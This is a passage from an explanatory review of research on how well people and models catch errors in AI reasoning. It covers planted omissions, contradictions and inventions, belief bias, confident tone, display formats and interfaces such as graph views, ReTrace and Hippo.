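Park and colleagues recruited 800 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each person saw one everyday scene, shown as an image and a short description. They then read an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, along with its verdict. They said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements without human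 review.

GPT-4 wrote the reasoning, and the researchers checked that it skipped no steps and kept to what the image and description showed. They then made three faulty versions of it. For an omission, they removed a sentence the verdict depended on and smoothed over the gap. For a contradiction, they rewrote a sentence to conflict with an earlier one. For an invention, which the paper calls a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that neither the image nor the description supported.

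Deleting step four from the solar answer would create an omission, because nothing would then connect 1,800 kilowatt-hours to $720. Adding that the household uses all of the panels' output would contradict step five. The 40-cent price is an invention if the household never told the assistant what it pays.

| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Sensitivity (*d*′) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | |
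| With an omission | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| With a contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |
| With an invention | 66.3% | 1.44 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, shows sensitivity, or *d*′ ("d prime"), which combines detection and false alarms in one number. The measure comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for perception and memory and later applied to reasoning, as *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* explains. The theory assumes that each piece of reasoning seems wrong to the reader to some degree. This degree varies from case to case but is higher on average for faulty reasoning, and the reader reports an error when it passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages for faulty and clean reasoning, in standard deviations.

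If the impressions follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

*d*′ = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve. A false-alarm rate of 15.5% gives −1.02, so the threshold lies 1.02 standard deviations above the average for clean reasoning. A detection rate of 39.4% gives −0.27, so the same threshold lies 0.27 above the average for reasoning with an omission. The two averages are therefore 0.75 apart.

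A reader who guesses has a *d*′ of zero, however often they object. The reader in the earlier table of 100 answers, who caught 40% of the errors and objected to 10% of the sound answers, has a *d*′ of 1.03. Under the same model, someone comparing a sound piece of reasoning with a faulty one would pick out the faulty one 70% of the time if the error was an omission, 86% if it was a contradiction and 85% if it was an invention.

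Each participant judged only one case, so these figures describe the group, not any single reader. They also come from paid crowd workers reading short pieces of reasoning, each with at most one planted error. Someone searching a long trace might miss more contradictions, because the conflicting sentences could be pages apart. Inventions may also be harder to catch outside the study, because participants had the image in front of them, while the household would have to find its electricity bill.

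### Why a missing step is hard to see

A reader can notice a contradiction by connecting two sentences on the page, but to notice an omission, the reader has to work out the complete argument and see which part is missing. If step four of the solar answer were missing, the reader would have to ask how 1,800 kilowatt-hours became $720, realise that the calculation needs a price, and see that the answer never gives one. This is closer to solving the problem than to checking a solution, so the reader loses some of the advantage of having the steps written out.

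Readers may also not think to look for what an answer leaves out. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) argue that people rarely consider what information they might be missing and so assume they have enough. They tested this with 1,261 participants, some of whom received only about half of the information about a hypothetical scenario.

However, leaving out a step is not always a mistake. People constantly leave out premises they expect others to supply, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have found the missing sentence too obvious to need stating. A participant could also have noticed the gap and still answered "no", because the question asked about factual or logical errors without saying that a missing step counted as one. The low detection rate for omissions may therefore partly reflect what people consider an error.

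Other omissions leave no gap in the argument, such as when a model relies on a hint in the question without mentioning it. *Correct but Incomplete CoT Explanations* reports tests in which a substantial share of such explanations still looked logically sound to human readers.

### Agreement with the verdict

Park and colleagues also varied whether the verdict matched the majority opinion recorded in the dataset. It matched in half of the conditions and was the opposite in the other half. They call the matching verdicts correct and the opposite ones incorrect, although they acknowledge that a majority opinion about a moral question is not an objective truth.

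Participants' agreement depended mostly on whether the verdict was correct. With clean reasoning, average agreement was 5.86 out of 7 for correct verdicts and 2.54 for incorrect ones. An omission in the reasoning lowered agreement with correct verdicts by only 0.7 points, to 5.15.

When reasoning contained an error, participants who missed it agreed with the verdict more than those who reported it (4.08 against 3.30) and trusted the system more (3.12 against 1.99). Those who missed the error gave nearly the same ratings as people who read clean reasoning. In 27.5% of the cases with an omission, the participant both missed it and gave a high rating for agreement or trust, about twice the share for contradictions or inventions. But people also missed about twice as many omissions. Among those who missed an error, the share giving a high rating was similar for omissions (45%) and contradictions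 (47%), so omissions do not seem to be especially persuasive once missed. (An appendix gives a higher share of missed omissions with high ratings, so these percentages are uncertain.)

The link between agreement and missed errors does not show which caused the other. People who agree with a verdict may check the reasoning less carefully, or people who find an error may then agree less. Participants answered the question about errors before the one about agreement. Inattentive participants might also have answered "no" to the first question and given middling ratings to the others. Park and colleagues say that their findings do not show that agreement reduces attention.

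The verdicts provide better evidence because the researchers assigned them at random. The next table shows the percentage of participants who reported an error with each kind of verdict, and the *d*′ calculated from them.

| Reasoning | Correct verdict: reported an error | Correct verdict: *d*′ | Incorrect verdict: reported an error | Incorrect verdict: *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | | 27% | |
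| With an omission | 31% | 1.25 | 48% | 0.56 |
| With a contradiction | 55% | 1.88 | 82% | 1.53 |
| With an invention | 51% | 1.78 | 78% | 1.39 |

When the verdict was correct, participants caught fewer errors of every kind, but they also raised far fewer false alarms, and their *d*′ was higher for all three kinds of error. The correct verdict seems to have made people less willing to object without making them worse at telling faulty reasoning from clean reasoning.

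It is less certain that they were better at it. Each group had about 100 people, so the 4% is about four people. If eight had raised a false alarm, *d*′ for omissions would be 0.91 instead of 1.25. Some of the 27% who objected to clean reasoning with an incorrect verdict may not have raised false alarms, since someone who thinks a verdict is wrong has reason to doubt the argument for it. The survey required only a yes or no, so it can't show how many of the participants who reported an error had found the planted one.

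### Belief bias

Psychologists have studied a similar effect, belief bias, since long before language models. It is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, whether or not the conclusion follows. *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) reports a classic experiment with 24 students. Each student read four short passages, assumed that everything in them was true, and judged whether a conclusion necessarily followed.

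In one problem, the premises were that nothing addictive is cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. They imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which most people find hard to believe. The conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes is true in the real world, but it does not follow from the premises, which would still hold if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things.

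| | Believable conclusion accepted | Unbelievable conclusion accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion follows | 92% | 46% |
| Conclusion does not follow | 92% | 8% |

The students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions followed from the passage. In a later experiment, Evans and colleagues told 32 other students to answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed. Of the conclusions that did not follow, these students still accepted 67% of the believable ones but only 6% of the unbelievable ones.

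One explanation is that people accept a believable conclusion without checking and examine the argument only if they doubt the conclusion. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, call this selective scrutiny. Evans and colleagues looked for it by recording students as they thought aloud. Students mentioned the conclusion but neither premise in 43% of problems with believable conclusions and 38% of those with unbelievable ones, a difference too small to explain the results. Students who checked by working from the premises to the conclusion showed less bias, but they still accepted 54% of the believable conclusions that did not follow.

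Alternatively, people may misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow. The premises about cigarettes do not rule out the believable conclusion, and some students may have thought that was enough. A household could make the same mistake with the solar answer if it checked whether the steps allowed for nine years instead of whether they established it.

*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) used signal detection theory to reanalyse 22 studies with 993 participants in total. It found that believable conclusions changed how willing people were to accept an argument, but did not generally change their ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones, although the effect depended on the individual's reasoning ability. The finding is evidence against the idea that people reason better about conclusions they doubt, which the acceptance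 rates seem to show because the students separated good arguments from bad ones only when the conclusions were unbelievable.

Park and colleagues' results, when split by verdict, suggest the same thing. Telling readers to be more suspicious of conclusions they like might therefore lead them to catch more errors but also raise more false alarms, without making them better at distinguishing errors from correct statements.

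### A confident tone

Park and colleagues also had GPT-4 rewrite the reasoning in different tones without changing its content. The confident version added words such as "definitely", and the hedged version added "might" and "perhaps", among others. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Tone did not significantly change average agreement, which stayed between 3.70 and 3.85, or average trust, which stayed between 2.56 and 2.70.

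The paper concludes that a confident tone suppresses error detection. It describes the tone figures as averages over the three kinds of planted error, but they are too low for that. Participants reported 58% of planted errors on average, and the average falls to 48% only if clean reasoning, where any reported error is a false alarm, is included. The tone figures therefore probably include clean reasoning too, in which case some of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. Like a correct verdict, confident wording may make people less willing to object rather than less able to see errors. However, the effect was largest for omissions, so confident wording probably did lead people to leave some real errors unreported.

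In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, the model's stated certainty affected readers' confidence, but most of those readers probably had little else to help them judge an exam question. People who already have an opinion about whether someone in a picture behaved badly may rely less on the model's certainty.

### Omissions by models

Park and colleagues also used GPT-5.2 to classify the errors in explanations that six models wrote for 200 scenes. They report that omissions were the most common kind of error for every model, appearing in roughly 56–68% of the explanations examined. If that is right, the most frequent error is also the one people notice least.

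The percentages may be misleading. In a separate check, GPT-5.2 found errors of any kind in only 23% of its own explanations, so the higher figures may be shares of the faulty explanations rather than of all explanations. With the same instructions, GPT-5.2 also reported errors in 20% of reasoning that people had verified as error-free, which is close to the 23%. Two human annotators agreed with 92% of its labels in a sample, but an explanation of a moral judgement can always state another premise, so someone has to decide which premises it needed.

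Like the participants, models had the most difficulty with omissions when Park and colleagues asked them the same question. The six models detected 30–68% of omissions, 70–94% of contradictions and 50–88% of inventions. In a test that repeated the question five times for each item, the models found every contradiction every time but noticed only 42% of the omissions even once. A second model checking an answer could therefore miss the same errors as the reader.

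The wording of the question made a large difference.

| Instructions to the model | Omissions detected | False alarms on clean reasoning | *d*′ for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a factual or logical error | 31% | 20% | 0.35 |
| Look for an omission, contradiction or invention, with definitions | 79% | 20% | 1.65 |
| Also check for a missing premise | 90% | 50% | 1.28 |

When given definitions, the model detected more than twice as many omissions and raised no more false alarms. When told to check specifically for missing premises, it detected even more, but it also objected to half of the clean reasoning, and its *d*′ fell. The model evidently missed some omissions at first because the original question did not say what counted as an error. The same may be true of people, but the researchers did not give participants the definitions.

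Park and colleagues suggest that people and models both miss omissions because there is nothing on the page to notice. Models may have an additional problem. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave language models an original document and an edited version, and tested whether they could identify the text that had been removed. The models only had to compare the two texts, not reconstruct an argument. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), they still did much worse at finding deletions than insertions.

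*AbsenceBench* suggests that language models may miss omissions because attention, the mechanism by which they relate parts of a text to each other, has nothing to attend to in a gap. Models did substantially better when a placeholder marked each place where text was missing. The solar answer could contain a similar marker, such as "electricity price: not given", but whoever adds it has to know that the calculation needs a price.

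## Step-by-step, code and graph views of reasoning

In the solar answer, the wrong price is separated from the steps it affects. A designer could change only how this reasoning is displayed, by showing one step at a time or drawing lines between steps that depend on each other. This should reduce extraneous load, the part of cognitive load that comes from presentation. A designer could also have the model organise its reasoning differently, for instance by writing a plan first. New displays helped people find errors in one experiment, but more organised reasoning did not in another.

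### One solution in four displays

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, compared ordinary text with three interactive displays. They used solutions to GSM8K problems, a collection of school-level word problems in mathematics. One problem asks for the area, in square feet, of a bathroom floor with 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length. (The floor is five feet by ten, so the area is 50 square feet.)

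The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet divide each solution into tagged parts. A "fact" tag marks information from the problem, such as the ten tiles. Other tags mark formulas, calculations, variables such as the width in feet, and steps described in words. One more tag marks the step with the planted error. A model then combined the tagged solution with a fixed template to produce a web page. All four displays of a solution use the same tags, so they should differ only in presentation if the model copied the content faithfully.

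The text display shows the problem, the reasoning in paragraphs and the answer. The step-through display shows one step at a time, with buttons to go forwards and back. The code display writes each step as a line of pseudo-code (a simplified programming notation for human readers), such as width = 10 × 6, and lists the current value of each variable. The graph display has a box for each given number, intermediate value and result. Lines between the boxes represent operations, and the reader follows the lines from left to right.

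The three interactive displays share some features that the text display lacks. They keep the problem in a panel to the left of the reasoning, with a short summary of its key numbers, and show each quantity in the same colour wherever it appears.

A graph of the solar answer would connect the 40-cent price to the $720 saving, the $900 yearly benefit and the nine-year payback. A reader who doubted the nine years could follow the lines backwards instead of searching the text. But the graph would not show that the household actually pays 25 cents.

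### The trial with 125 students

Zhou and colleagues recruited 129 undergraduates at two American universities and assigned each one at random to a display. They left out four students who spent less than 20 or more than 400 seconds per solution on average. Each student judged ten solutions in a classroom without a time limit and had to name the faulty step in any solution they thought was wrong. Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, each with a different kind of error, such as a miscalculation, a missing step or a faulty unit conversion.

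| Display | Judgement accuracy | Error localisation | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Step-through | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Students who used any of the three interactive displays judged solutions more accurately than students who read text, and they named the faulty step more often. All of these differences were statistically significant, with the strongest evidence for the graph (p = 0.003 for accuracy and p < 0.001 for naming the faulty step) and the weakest for the step-through display (p = 0.047 and p = 0.045). The three displays did not differ significantly from each other.

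Times did not differ significantly between any two displays. They varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 36 to 41 seconds, so a seven-second gap between averages is weak evidence that the graph saves time.

### Nine wrong solutions out of ten

A student who called every solution wrong without reading any would have scored 90%, higher than any of the four groups. Accuracy in this trial is therefore a poor measure of how well people judged the solutions.

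Each group's accuracy limits how many errors it could have caught. With nine wrong solutions out of ten, accuracy is 0.9*d* + 0.1(1 − *f*), where *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The text group caught 71% of the errors if it raised no false alarms, and 82% if it rejected every right solution. The same calculation gives 84% to 95% for the graph group, so the graph group caught more errors than the text group whatever their false-alarm rates were. The ranges for the step-through display (78% to 90%) and the code display (81% to 92%) overlap with the range for text.

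Localisation is a better measure, because someone who calls every solution wrong still has to name the faulty step. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a random guess would find that step 14% to 25% of the time. Zhou and colleagues do not make clear whether their localisation figures cover all wrong solutions or only those that students called wrong. The graph group did clearly better than the text group either way. Even if the figures cover only the latter, the graph group found the error in at least 72% of all wrong solutions and the text group in at most 54%.

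If the figures cover all wrong solutions, students failed to locate 34% of errors with text and 15% with the graph, and took about the same time with each. In the model of checking time, making the example answer twice as easy to search had the same effect.

The trial collected little data on false alarms, where a student judges a right solution to be wrong. Each student judged only one right solution, so there were about 31 such judgements per display. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the margin of error for a group would be about 14 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that interactive displays promote more appropriate reliance, but appropriate reliance also includes accepting right answers.

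The researchers explain that a balanced trial would have needed 18 solutions per student, nine right and nine wrong, and that this would have been too tiring. But a balanced trial needs that many only if every student has to see every kind of error. They could have given each student five right and five wrong solutions and rotated the kinds of error across students.

The high share of wrong solutions may also have changed how students searched. A student who has found errors in the first five solutions has good reason to expect one in the sixth and to keep looking until they find it. Users of a good assistant rarely encounter errors, and if the low-prevalence effect extends to arguments, they will miss a larger share of them. We cannot tell from the trial how much a graph would help these users.

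The reported statistics also contain a mistake. Zhou and colleagues used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares several groups by ranking their scores, to look for an overall difference between the displays. They report the same result for accuracy, localisation and time (H = 13.12, p = 0.004). Three different outcomes are very unlikely to produce identical values, and such a strong result for time would be surprising when the average times are so close. Perhaps the researchers copied one result into the other two places. The separate comparisons with text are better evidence because their statistics differ for accuracy and localisation, but only a new analysis of the data could establish the correct results.

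### Which feature helped

Even if the numbers are right, the trial can't show that the graph itself helped. The interactive displays all kept the problem beside the reasoning, summarised its numbers and used consistent colours. They did not differ significantly from each other, so these shared features could account for the whole improvement. For example, a student could notice from the summary that a solution used the wrong number of tiles, without following the graph. To test this, researchers would have to add these three features to the text display.

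Most students gave each feature a neutral or positive rating, but people may like a feature that does not help them. The ratings can also be hard to interpret. In the code group, 57% gave a neutral or positive rating to seeing one step at a time, although Zhou and colleagues describe the code display as the one that did not show steps this way.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between displays for any single kind of error. This was true even of missing steps, which a graph might be expected to reveal especially well, since a missing step could leave a box with no line leading to it. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that the benefits apply to errors in general. It could also mean that about 31 judgements per display were too few to detect a difference for any one kind.

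The task was also easy compared with checking a long AI answer. The students had all taken mathematics beyond high school and were checking solutions to problems written for children. Each solution took about a minute to check and required no information beyond the problem itself. A graph of one of the long reasoning traces that Chen, Sritharan and colleagues examined might need about 90 boxes and be harder to follow than the text. Zhou and colleagues themselves mention visual complexity as a drawback of graphs.

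### Plain steps, plans and subproblems

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, kept the display much the same and varied how the model organised its reasoning. They had GPT-5 solve problems in six formats:

- a direct answer, with no request for reasoning
- plain steps
- several separate solutions, with a score for how far they agreed
- a plan, followed by a solution that carries it out
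- a series of smaller problems, solved in order
- a general template for that type of problem, filled in with the details.

The problems involved arithmetic, logic or facts from several passages of text. Lim and colleagues kept only the 27 of 140 that GPT-5 solved correctly in all six formats, and chose nine of these for a test of error detection. Fifty students each saw one of the nine problems in all six formats, in random order. Some of the six versions contained a single planted error, either a miscalculation or a false premise. For each version, students could choose "No error", a particular step or "I cannot determine".

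The published localisation figures exclude students who missed the error or could not tell where it was. The table also gives the share of all faulty traces in which students named the right step, calculated from the published counts.

| Format | Right step, if the student named a step | Right step, all faulty traces | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% (15 of 25) | 57.7% (15 of 26) | 12.5% (3 of 24) |
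| Plain steps | 95.5% (21 of 22) | 87.5% (21 of 24) | 7.7% (2 of 26) |
| Several solutions | 73.2% (30 of 41) | 65.2% (30 of 46) | 12.5% (13 of 104) |
| Plan first | 57.1% (12 of 21) | 50.0% (12 of 24) | 19.2% (5 of 26) |
| Smaller problems | 90.5% (19 of 21) | 73.1% (19 of 26) | 20.8% (5 of 24) |
| Template | 52.2% (12 of 23) | 44.4% (12 of 27) | 17.4% (4 of 23) |

Students were best at locating errors, and raised the fewest false alarms, when the reasoning was shown in plain steps. Lim and colleagues conclude that more structure does not reliably help people evaluate reasoning. Students noticed that something was wrong in 92% to 96% of faulty traces in every format, so the formats differed mainly in whether students could find the error.

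However, most of the percentages come from about two dozen judgements, so the ranking depends on a few answers. In the published figures, one student named the wrong step when shown plain steps, and two did when shown the format with smaller problems. If two more students had named the wrong step with plain steps, the format with smaller problems would have come first. The false-alarm rates for plain steps and for plans differ by only three answers out of 26, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.42).

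The difference in localisation between plain steps and plans is harder to dismiss as chance. Taken alone, it has a p-value of about 0.004, based on the published counts. Correcting for all 15 possible pairs of the six formats raises that to about 0.06.

Lim and colleagues also counted "I cannot determine" as a false alarm when the trace was correct, so some of the false alarms may have come from students who were unsure. They planted errors in the factual questions only for the smaller-problems and template formats, so students with a factual question saw only correct traces in the other four. The false-alarm rates for plain steps and for smaller problems therefore come from different mixtures of questions.

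Practice may also explain the high detection rates. Each student saw the same problem six times, so by the third or fourth version they probably knew the solution and could notice when a number changed. In Park and colleagues' experiment, people saw a single piece of reasoning and reported 39% to 69% of planted errors, depending on the kind of error. The random order prevents practice from favouring one format over another, but practice still makes all six look easier to check than they would be in ordinary use.

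### Preferred and effective formats

Lim and colleagues emphasise that students preferred formats other than the ones that helped them most. Of the 50 students asked which format was the most helpful overall, 13 chose the plan, narrowly ahead of plain steps and smaller problems, which 11 students each chose.

Students' answers to more specific questions often matched their performance. Sixteen students said plain steps made it easiest to detect errors, compared with nine for smaller problems and six for the plan. Smaller problems received the most votes for making errors easy to locate, with thirteen compared with ten for plain steps, and students did locate errors well in that format.

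The clearest mismatch is between students' confidence and their accuracy. Sixteen students said the plan made them most confident when deciding whether to trust the reasoning, and only four said this of plain steps. Yet when students named a faulty step in a plan-based trace, they were right only 57% of the time. A plan may make readers feel they understand the reasoning without making any particular step easier to test.

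Lim and colleagues also warn that people may trust the preferred formats without wanting to verify them, but the ratings in their study give little support for this. Students were slightly more willing to rely on plain steps than on plans (4.04 against 3.88 out of 5). Asked whether they would verify the reasoning, from 1 (definitely would) to 5 (would not), they gave plain steps 2.44 and plans 2.64, a small difference given how much individual ratings varied.

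In Zhou and colleagues' trial, preference and performance matched better for the graph, which received the highest ratings for understanding, for identifying errors and as a format for studying mathematics in future. Students who used the step-through display rated it relatively low for understanding and identifying errors, even though they found more errors than the text group. Each student used only one display, so the ratings compare groups of students and do not record anyone's choice between displays.

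Schröppel's participants also rated self-contained steps more highly, but they did not judge solutions more accurately with them. A company that chose a display based on user ratings could therefore choose one that doesn't help people catch errors.

### How far the two studies conflict

Zhou and colleagues changed the display and tried to keep the reasoning the same, while Lim and colleagues changed the reasoning and divided every format into numbered steps. So Lim and colleagues did not test whether a graph of plain steps is better than a list of them, and Zhou and colleagues did not test whether a plan helps. Both results could be true if people check a simple chain of steps best and a good display makes that chain easier to follow.

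The studies don't conflict if graphs and plans are treated as different remedies. A graph shows relations that the reader would otherwise have to work out, whereas a plan adds text that the reader also has to check. Plans also didn't make the structure of the reasoning much easier to see. When Lim and colleagues asked which step changed to a different approach, 60% of responses to plan-based traces identified one, compared with 58% for plain steps.

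A plan may also make an error's location ambiguous. Suppose the solar answer began with a plan to multiply the household's consumption by 40 cents and then did so in step six. A reader who named step six would have found the wrong price but might be marked wrong. Of the 12 students who named the right step in plan-based traces, none chose the type of error that the researchers had planted, compared with ten out of 21 for plain steps. Plans may therefore have done poorly partly because of how the researchers planted and scored the errors. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that differences in length, wording and detail may also have affected the results.

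The two studies also differ too much to compare their figures for plain text. Students named the right step in 66% of cases in Zhou and colleagues' trial and in 95.5% in Lim and colleagues' study, where they saw each problem repeatedly and had only two kinds of error to find.

An experiment could settle the question by varying the reasoning and the display separately. Researchers could have a model solve each problem with and without a plan, then show both solutions as text and as a graph, with the same supporting panel and colours. Half the solutions should be right, and no one should see the same problem twice. If the graph helps by showing how the steps depend on each other, it should help people locate errors whether or not the model used a plan.

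### Correcting one step and regenerating the rest

Once the household finds the wrong price, it could tell the assistant in the chat that electricity costs 25 cents, but the assistant might then write ten new steps, including new versions of those the household has already checked. Some tools instead let the user correct a single step and have the model redo only the steps after it.

*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. It presents two tools for analysing data with a language model. One shows the model's assumptions and code one step at a time, and the user can edit each step before continuing. The other divides the whole task into assumptions, a plan and code, all of which the user can edit. Eighteen people with data analysis experience used both tools and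 an ordinary chat assistant, for two tasks each.

The researchers chose tasks that the AI always got wrong without help. In one, the user asked for the five highest-rated Nivea products, and the AI overlooked some of the company's sub-brands. Participants knew they were responsible for finding such mistakes. They felt more in control with the two editing tools and found it easier to verify the AI's responses and intervene, but they did not complete more tasks or work faster.

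In 31 of the 108 attempts, participants said they had finished while errors remained. This happened in 13 of 36 attempts with the chat assistant, ten with the tool that divided the whole task and eight with the step-by-step tool. One would expect this order if editing helped people check, but the differences are not statistically significant. The participants were also thinking aloud, which may have changed how carefully they worked.

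Even when a tool preserves the checked steps before a correction, regenerating the steps after it can erase the user's edits. This happened when someone edited a later part and then changed an earlier one, and some participants avoided making corrections as a result.

Schröppel's interface with self-contained steps also lets users make corrections. The model labels the parts of each step as a goal, a premise or a partial result. When a user comments on a faulty step, the system sends the comment and all earlier steps to the model, which continues from there.

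Each of Schröppel's 80 participants judged two wrong solutions. Only 13 of the 37 who used the new format (35%) correctly identified at least one as wrong, compared with 24 of the 43 who saw ordinary reasoning (56%). Among those who identified a mistake, feedback led to a right answer 36% of the time with the new format and 60% with ordinary reasoning. The difference in how often feedback worked is not significant, and a rough calculation puts the difference in recognition just short of significance. Neither result suggests that the interface helped people correct the model.

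*Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from a different group than the graph study, describes a system that lets users edit the reasoning directly, as they would a document. The system compares the edited text with the original, then condenses the part before the edit, highlights the edit and removes most of what follows. Another model rewrites the result as guidance, and the original model then solves the problem again.

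The model initially got 54% of hard science and mathematics problems right. This rose to 65% with ordinary chat and 75% with editing after one round of correction, and to 80% with chat and 87% with editing after four. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues also report that editing used about 40% fewer tokens.

However, the corrections in these large tests came from a program that had the reference solutions. The tests show that a model responds better to an edited trace than to a complaint in a chat, but not that people can find the step to edit. Students from leading universities made corrections by hand on 200 problems that the model had failed, and reached a right answer within four rounds on 172 of them, compared with 150 for the program. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues used this comparison to argue that the program is a realistic substitute for a person, but they did not compare students who edited the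 reasoning with students who used chat.

The method depends on the user finding the error and correcting it properly. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues warn that the model may follow a wrong correction and generate a justification for it. If the household corrects the buying price in step four to 25 cents, regeneration should give the right answer. But if the household also assumes that the grid pays 25 cents for surplus electricity, the benefit rises to $900, and the model's answer will again be that the panels pay for themselves in nine years.

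## Showing a summary first and details on request

A graph or step-through display includes every step, although the reader may need to look closely at only one or two. Progressive disclosure means showing a short overview first and the details on request. For example, a print window can show the number of copies and keep the paper settings behind a "More" button. The "Thinking" section that Claude users can open above a response works the same way.

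The idea is older than language models. *ReTrace* cites a 1986 book on interface design by Donald Norman and Stephen Draper, and a rule for displaying data that Ben Shneiderman proposed in 1996: "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". Hiding details should reduce extraneous load, but the reader then has to decide which, if any, to open.

### An early test on software that rates emotions

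Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, applied the idea to algorithms whose workings users cannot normally see. They built the E-meter, a gauge that moves as someone writes about an experience and shows how positive or negative the text is. The software calculates an overall rating by combining positive and negative weights for the 600 words that best predicted people's emotion ratings in an earlier project.

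The E-meter has a document-level view, which shows only the overall rating, and a word-level view, which also shows how each word contributes to it. *What Are You Hiding?* (2018) describes an experiment that randomly assigned users of the same software to see the gauge alone or with highlighted words. The highlights stayed on the screen, so people could reread their text and compare the words with the rating.

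A reasoning summary is harder to check than the E-meter's overall rating. The rating comes directly from the word weights, so it cannot disagree with the details, but a language model's summary can disagree with the reasoning trace. People using the E-meter also know how they felt about the experience, so they can judge the rating without opening the details, whereas the household with the solar answer doesn't know whether nine years is right.

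### Four tools for AI answers

Several recent tools add such layers to AI answers. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, which turns a reasoning trace into a tree of topics that the user can edit. *ReTrace* sorts a trace into phases. ReasonDiag, by Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, maps which steps depend on which and marks suspected errors. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that leads food scientists from a summary of the evidence to its sources.

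| Tool | Participants | Compared with | What the user study reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippo | 16 | Plain text that users could edit | Ratings and interviews |
| ReTrace | 18 | Plain text | Ratings, understanding of the trace, judgements of the answer |
| ReasonDiag | 16 | Nothing | Ratings and interviews |
| VArify | 6 | Nothing | Ratings, interviews and observations |

Only the ReTrace study measured how accurately people judged answers, and none of the four measured what share of known errors people found.

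In **Hippo**, DeepSeek R1 writes the reasoning, and GPT-4o sorts it into a tree of topics and subtopics. If someone asks where to go for spring break, the tree might have a branch about beaches, with Cancun and some quieter places below it. Hippo adds one branch at a time and pauses where the user could supply missing information, such as a budget. The user can also add, edit or delete parts of the tree. R1 then writes its response from the edited reasoning. Pointing at a sentence in the response highlights related parts of the tree. GPT-4o finds these links by comparing meanings, so they don't show which reasoning produced the sentence.

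Hippo starts with its tree fully open and lets users collapse a branch into a summary, which reverses the usual order of progressive disclosure. None of the 16 participants collapsed a branch while the tree was growing, and only three did so afterwards. One participant suggested starting with a closed tree that users could expand.

Participants used Hippo for one dilemma and editable text for another. On seven-point scales, they rated Hippo higher on average for making sense of the reasoning (6.44 against 5.19) and for control (5.75 against 4.19). They also felt more aware of the model's assumptions with Hippo (6.25 against 4.69) and more confident about their decision (6.06 against 5.06). Satisfaction with the response and caution in reading it did not differ significantly. Only the differences in sense-making and control would remain significant after a strict correction for the nine ratings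 Pang and colleagues tested.

They conclude that Hippo lets users quickly identify and interrupt erroneous output, but the responses in the study contained no known errors. The dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of parents with cognitive decline, also had no right answers, so the study can't show whether the extra confidence was justified. Seven participants felt more cautious about the final response with Hippo and seven felt less cautious. One of the less cautious participants trusted the response to reflect their own feedback.

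ReTrace uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort a DeepSeek R1 reasoning trace into up to four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, rechecking it and giving the final answer. The user first sees a one-sentence summary of each phase. Clicking a phase shows its parts, also with summaries, and clicking a part shows the original lines. One layout arranges the phases as blocks that fill the screen, and another places them along a timeline.

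Collapsing the rechecking phase can hide a lot of repetition. In two of the study's three traces, rechecking took up 65% and 88% of the steps, so collapsing it would leave about a third of one trace and an eighth of the other visible.

Each participant used the blocks, the timeline and plain text, with a different problem each time. They then described the model's strategy, and two researchers who did not know which display a participant had used scored the descriptions from 0 to 2. The median score was 1.5 with either layout and 1 with plain text. Participants also estimated how much of the trace was rechecking. Their median error was 0.3 percentage points with the layouts and 14.6 with plain text, but the layouts displayed the correct figure. The blocks reduced the median workload rating from 20.5 to 12.5 out of 100, and 17 of the 18 participants preferred one of the layouts to plain text.

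The layouts didn't make people better at judging the answers, but the questions were so easy that almost every judgement was correct with any display. The study therefore can't show whether the layouts would help with harder questions. It does show that people can understand and like a trace much better without judging its answer more accurately.

ReasonDiag splits a trace into sentences, picks out those that make a checkable claim, and works out which earlier sentences each one relies on. It then searches the web for evidence about factual claims. For logical steps, a language model translates the sentences into formulas, and a solver program tests whether the conclusion follows.

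The overview places all the steps on a line, with red arcs running from each suspected error to the later steps it affects. Below it, a second view groups the steps into sections with short summaries. A step that looks right but depends on a suspected error has a green centre and a red outline. Clicking a suspected error opens the evidence against it, and the original text is available beside the diagrams.

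ReasonDiag might not flag the wrong price in the solar answer, because a web search could show that 40 cents is a plausible price for electricity.

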